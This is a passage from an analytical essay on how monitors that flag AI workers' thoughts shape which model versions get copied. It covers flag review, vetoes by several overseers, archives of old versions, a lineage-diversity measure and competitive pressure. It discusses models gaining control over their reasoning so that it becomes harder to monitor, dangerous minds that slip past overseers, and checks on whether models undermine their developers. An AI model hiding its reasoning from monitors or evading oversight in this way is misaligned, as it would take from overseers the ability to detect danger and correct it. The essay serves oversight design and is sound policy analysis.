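The more thoughts an overseer reads, the more carefully it has to keep the results from the people who order copies. A company could be quite careless about this with the milder flag rates, but even a 1% leak matters with the million-thought record.

Another leak arises because AI developers often train new models on text that earlier models wrote. Redwood Research warns that a later model could inherit hard-to-monitor reasoning from that text, and thinks this could well matter more than OpenAI's accident. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) supports part of this worry. It reports that both reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over its reasoning. A model with more control could hide more, though the researchers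 call control an imperfect measure of monitorability. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, under OpenAI's guidelines developers should track where they have used a misaligned model's output so they can undo its effects if necessary.

Developers can reward a model for reasoning that makes its answer easier to predict, which doesn't require a monitor's verdict. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried a reward of this kind on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in each case. A company that selected workers this way would favour those that explained themselves well, and a curious worker might do as well as a cautious one. But a worker that explained a dangerous plan clearly would also score well, so the company would still need another way to stop it.

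### Clearing mistaken flags

If the company did let flags affect copying, it could first check whether they were correct. Suppose reviewers clear 90% of each lineage's flags. The flag rate then falls from 2% to 0.2% for the curious lineage and from 0.5% to 0.05% for the cautious one, and the curious share after 100 generations is 46% instead of 18%, the same result as the 10% leak in the table. But reviewers might find ordinary thinking easier to understand. If they clear 90% of the cautious lineage's flags but only half of the curious lineage's, the curious share after 100 generations is about 28%.

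Reviewers will also clear some flags that were correct. In the earlier example with ten million thoughts, the monitor flagged 99 dangerous thoughts and about 10,000 harmless ones. If reviewers clear 95% of the mistaken flags and wrongly clear 5% of the correct ones, about 500 mistaken flags and 94 correct ones remain. The share of flags that are correct rises from 1% to 16%, and five of the flagged dangerous thoughts go unpunished. A second, independent review with the same error rates would raise the share to 78% and let through about five more. It would help much less if the second reviewers misunderstood the same thoughts as the first.

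The greater difficulty is the amount of work. With 2,000 workers and a million thoughts per worker, that monitor would produce about two million flags a quarter. At five minutes per flag, the company would need roughly 370 full-time reviewers. It would probably use software instead, which might repeat the monitor's mistakes if it had learned from the same examples.

A competitor could avoid this expense by treating every flag as correct. It would lose some good workers, but that might matter little if it had plenty of cautious ones. A regulator could require companies to review flags before acting on them, and test the reviewers by mixing in thoughts it already knew to be harmless or dangerous.

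### How many overseers should be able to block a copy?

If several overseers can each block a copy, their mistakes add up. Suppose five independent overseers inspect every worker, and each flags curious workers 2% of the time and cautious ones 0.5% of the time. The chance that all five let a worker through is 0.98^5, or about 90%, for a curious worker and 0.995^5, or about 97.5%, for a cautious one. After 100 generations, the curious share is 0.05%, the same as after 500 generations with a single overseer.

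A company might still want all five, because one overseer can miss something that another catches. If each has a 60% chance of recognising a truly dangerous mind, the chance that at least one does is 99%. But the company could require more than one overseer to agree before blocking a copy.

| Flags needed to block a copy | Curious share after 100 generations | Chance of blocking a dangerous mind |
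|---|---|---|
| One, from a single overseer | 18% | 60% |
| One, from any of five overseers | 0.05% | 99% |
| Two, from any of five overseers | 41% | 91% |
| Three, from any of five overseers | 49.8% | 68% |

Requiring two flags out of five does better than a single overseer in both columns, because independent overseers seldom make the same mistake about a harmless worker but often agree about a dangerous one. But it lets through 9% of dangerous minds, compared with 1% when any overseer can block a copy. If a mind might release a deadly virus, the lower rate could be worth losing the curious lineage. The advantage also depends on the overseers being independent, because if all five always gave the same verdict, every rule would have the same result as a single overseer.

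OpenAI's guidelines take the stricter approach to training. IT之家 reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case for a training run, and that each should be able to veto the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would go further and also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff. These vetoes concern whether to train a model, and there are good reasons to make it easy to stop a dangerous training run. But if the same people could each block a version because its thoughts seemed strange, its thoughts would have to seem normal to all of them for it to be approved.

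A company can decide how its own overseers vote, but it has less control when a regulator, an insurer and a large customer each require a clean record by their own standards. Those vetoes would add up even if each organisation were fairly tolerant, and probably only a government could make them accept a shared decision.

### Drawing some copies from an archive

The company could also guarantee the curious lineage a small number of copies. Suppose it fills 99% of its posts in the usual way, with flags counting against workers, and fills the last 1% from an archive that holds both lineages equally. If q is the curious share, the share in the next generation is:

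0.99 × 0.98q / [0.98q + 0.995(1 − q)] + 0.005

The fraction is the curious share after selection, and the 0.005 is the curious half of the 1% of posts filled from the archive each quarter. The share settles at about 23%. With 2,000 workers, the company would take only 20 from the archive each quarter, ten of them curious, and would end up with about 465 curious workers. Most of these would descend from workers drawn in earlier quarters, because selection is slow enough for each draw to leave copies for many years. To keep the curious share at 40%, the company would have to fill about 3.5% of its posts from the archive each quarter.

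Drawing workers from the archive is much less effective with the million-thought record. Selection removes most of the curious workers within a generation or two of their arrival, so taking 1% of workers from the archive keeps the curious share at only about 0.8%. The company would have to take 31% of its workers from the archive to keep that share at 23%.

The archive would also bring back dangerous minds that flags had correctly removed. If one in a hundred of the workers it supplied was dangerous, the company would get another dangerous worker about every 15 months. The company could exclude any version it had confirmed was dangerous, but someone would have to decide what counts as confirmed. It could also keep archived workers away from dangerous materials at first, which would be feasible for 20 workers a quarter. But that might remove much of the benefit if the company wanted curious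 workers for projects involving those materials.

How the company draws from the archive matters as much as how much it draws. If the archive holds one file of the curious version and 999 files of the cautious version, saved on different days, and the company picks files at random, it will hardly ever restore a curious worker. Archived workers will also be out of date. If this made them 20% less productive, the company would lose 0.2% of its output each quarter with a 1% draw, and a competitor without an archive would avoid that loss.

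### Keeping old versions

Storing a version is cheaper than running it. In 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. A developer can also keep part of a version it has rejected, as OpenAI did when it kept the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra for further training.

Storing a file does not stop a lineage's share from falling to zero, and the file can reverse that loss only if somebody still wants to run it. Giving a body outside the company a copy and the right to run it would therefore help.

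Keeping files in more places makes them safer from loss but easier to steal. Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year of losing its copy and a 0.1% chance of a theft, and nobody replaces lost copies. Over a century, a version stored at one site has a 37% chance of surviving and about a 10% chance of being stolen. With five independent sites, its chance of surviving rises to 90%, but the chance of a theft rises to about 39%. This slightly overstates the theft risk because it counts thefts from sites that have already lost their copies. The extra copies would be well worth that risk for a harmless, curious chemist, but far too dangerous for a mind that knew how to make a nerve agent and wanted to use it.

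Companies have their own reason to keep old versions, since they may need to go back to one if a new version turns out badly. According to thezvi, OpenAI's guidelines include the ability to roll back a training run. But a company would mainly want to keep recent versions that it trusted, and might delete the ones its monitor had rejected. Someone outside the company would have to insist on keeping the rejected versions.

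### Counting lineages

None of these rules will work well if nobody notices that a lineage is disappearing. The company could track its effective number of lineages, which is:

D = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + ...)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the lineages' shares of the workforce, and the sum in brackets is the chance that two workers picked at random belong to the same lineage. Two equally common lineages give a D of 2. When the curious share falls to 18%, D is about 1.4. When only one worker in 2,000 is curious, D is about 1.001, though a simple count of lineages would still give two.

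A regulator could require the company to draw more workers from its archive whenever D fell below some limit. With two lineages, a limit of 1.5 would mean keeping the rarer one above about 21%. The 1% archive draw is just enough to do this at the milder flag rates. An inspector could check compliance from copying records alone.

But the measure is easy to cheat. A company could save the cautious version on ten different days, call the results ten lineages, and report a D of 10. To prevent this, the inspector can count two workers from similar lineages as a partial match when calculating D. If two equally common lineages have a similarity of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, D falls from 2 to about 1.05. If their similarity is 0.3, it falls to about 1.54. The inspector would then need a way to measure how similarly two versions think, perhaps by giving them the same open-ended problems. Disagreements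 about how alike today's AI models are show how hard that can be.

A target for D would also discourage a company from removing a dangerous lineage. If the company had two lineages and discovered that one was planning to poison people, it should remove that one at once, even though D would fall to 1. The rule would need an exception for such cases, and someone outside the company would need to check that the company wasn't using the exception to get rid of workers who merely disagreed with it.

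### Competitors that copy only unflagged minds

A company that followed these rules would have to compete with others that didn't. Suppose two companies start out the same size, and the rules reduce one company's growth by 0.2% a quarter. After 100 quarters it has about 45% of their combined business. That loss is modest, and discoveries by curious workers might more than make up for it. But customers might pay extra for workers that no monitor had ever flagged, and a government might accept only such workers. The company that followed the rules would then lose market share much faster.

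OpenAI has complained of a similar problem with safety precautions in general. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, and that this somewhat weakened its competitive position. OpenAI wants common standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind, but its proposal doesn't specify how to enforce them or what governments should do. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could set rules for copying, but its founders would have to want them, and a rule that protected often-flagged minds would be hard to defend after a serious accident.

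Someone would also have to check that companies weren't quietly using flags to choose which versions to copy. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers' intentions, and OpenAI will show them flagged behaviour, versions saved during training, and records of how staff intervened. An inspector checking how flags were used would need much the same material. But thezvi thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI can also ask the assessors to leave confidential evidence out of their reports.

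An inspector at the chemical company could compare flags with copying orders, but flags are so rare at the milder rates that it might take years of records to detect a small effect of flags on copying. A company with something to hide could also stop keeping those records. And a competitor in a country without inspectors could keep copying only unflagged minds and sell their work to everyone else.
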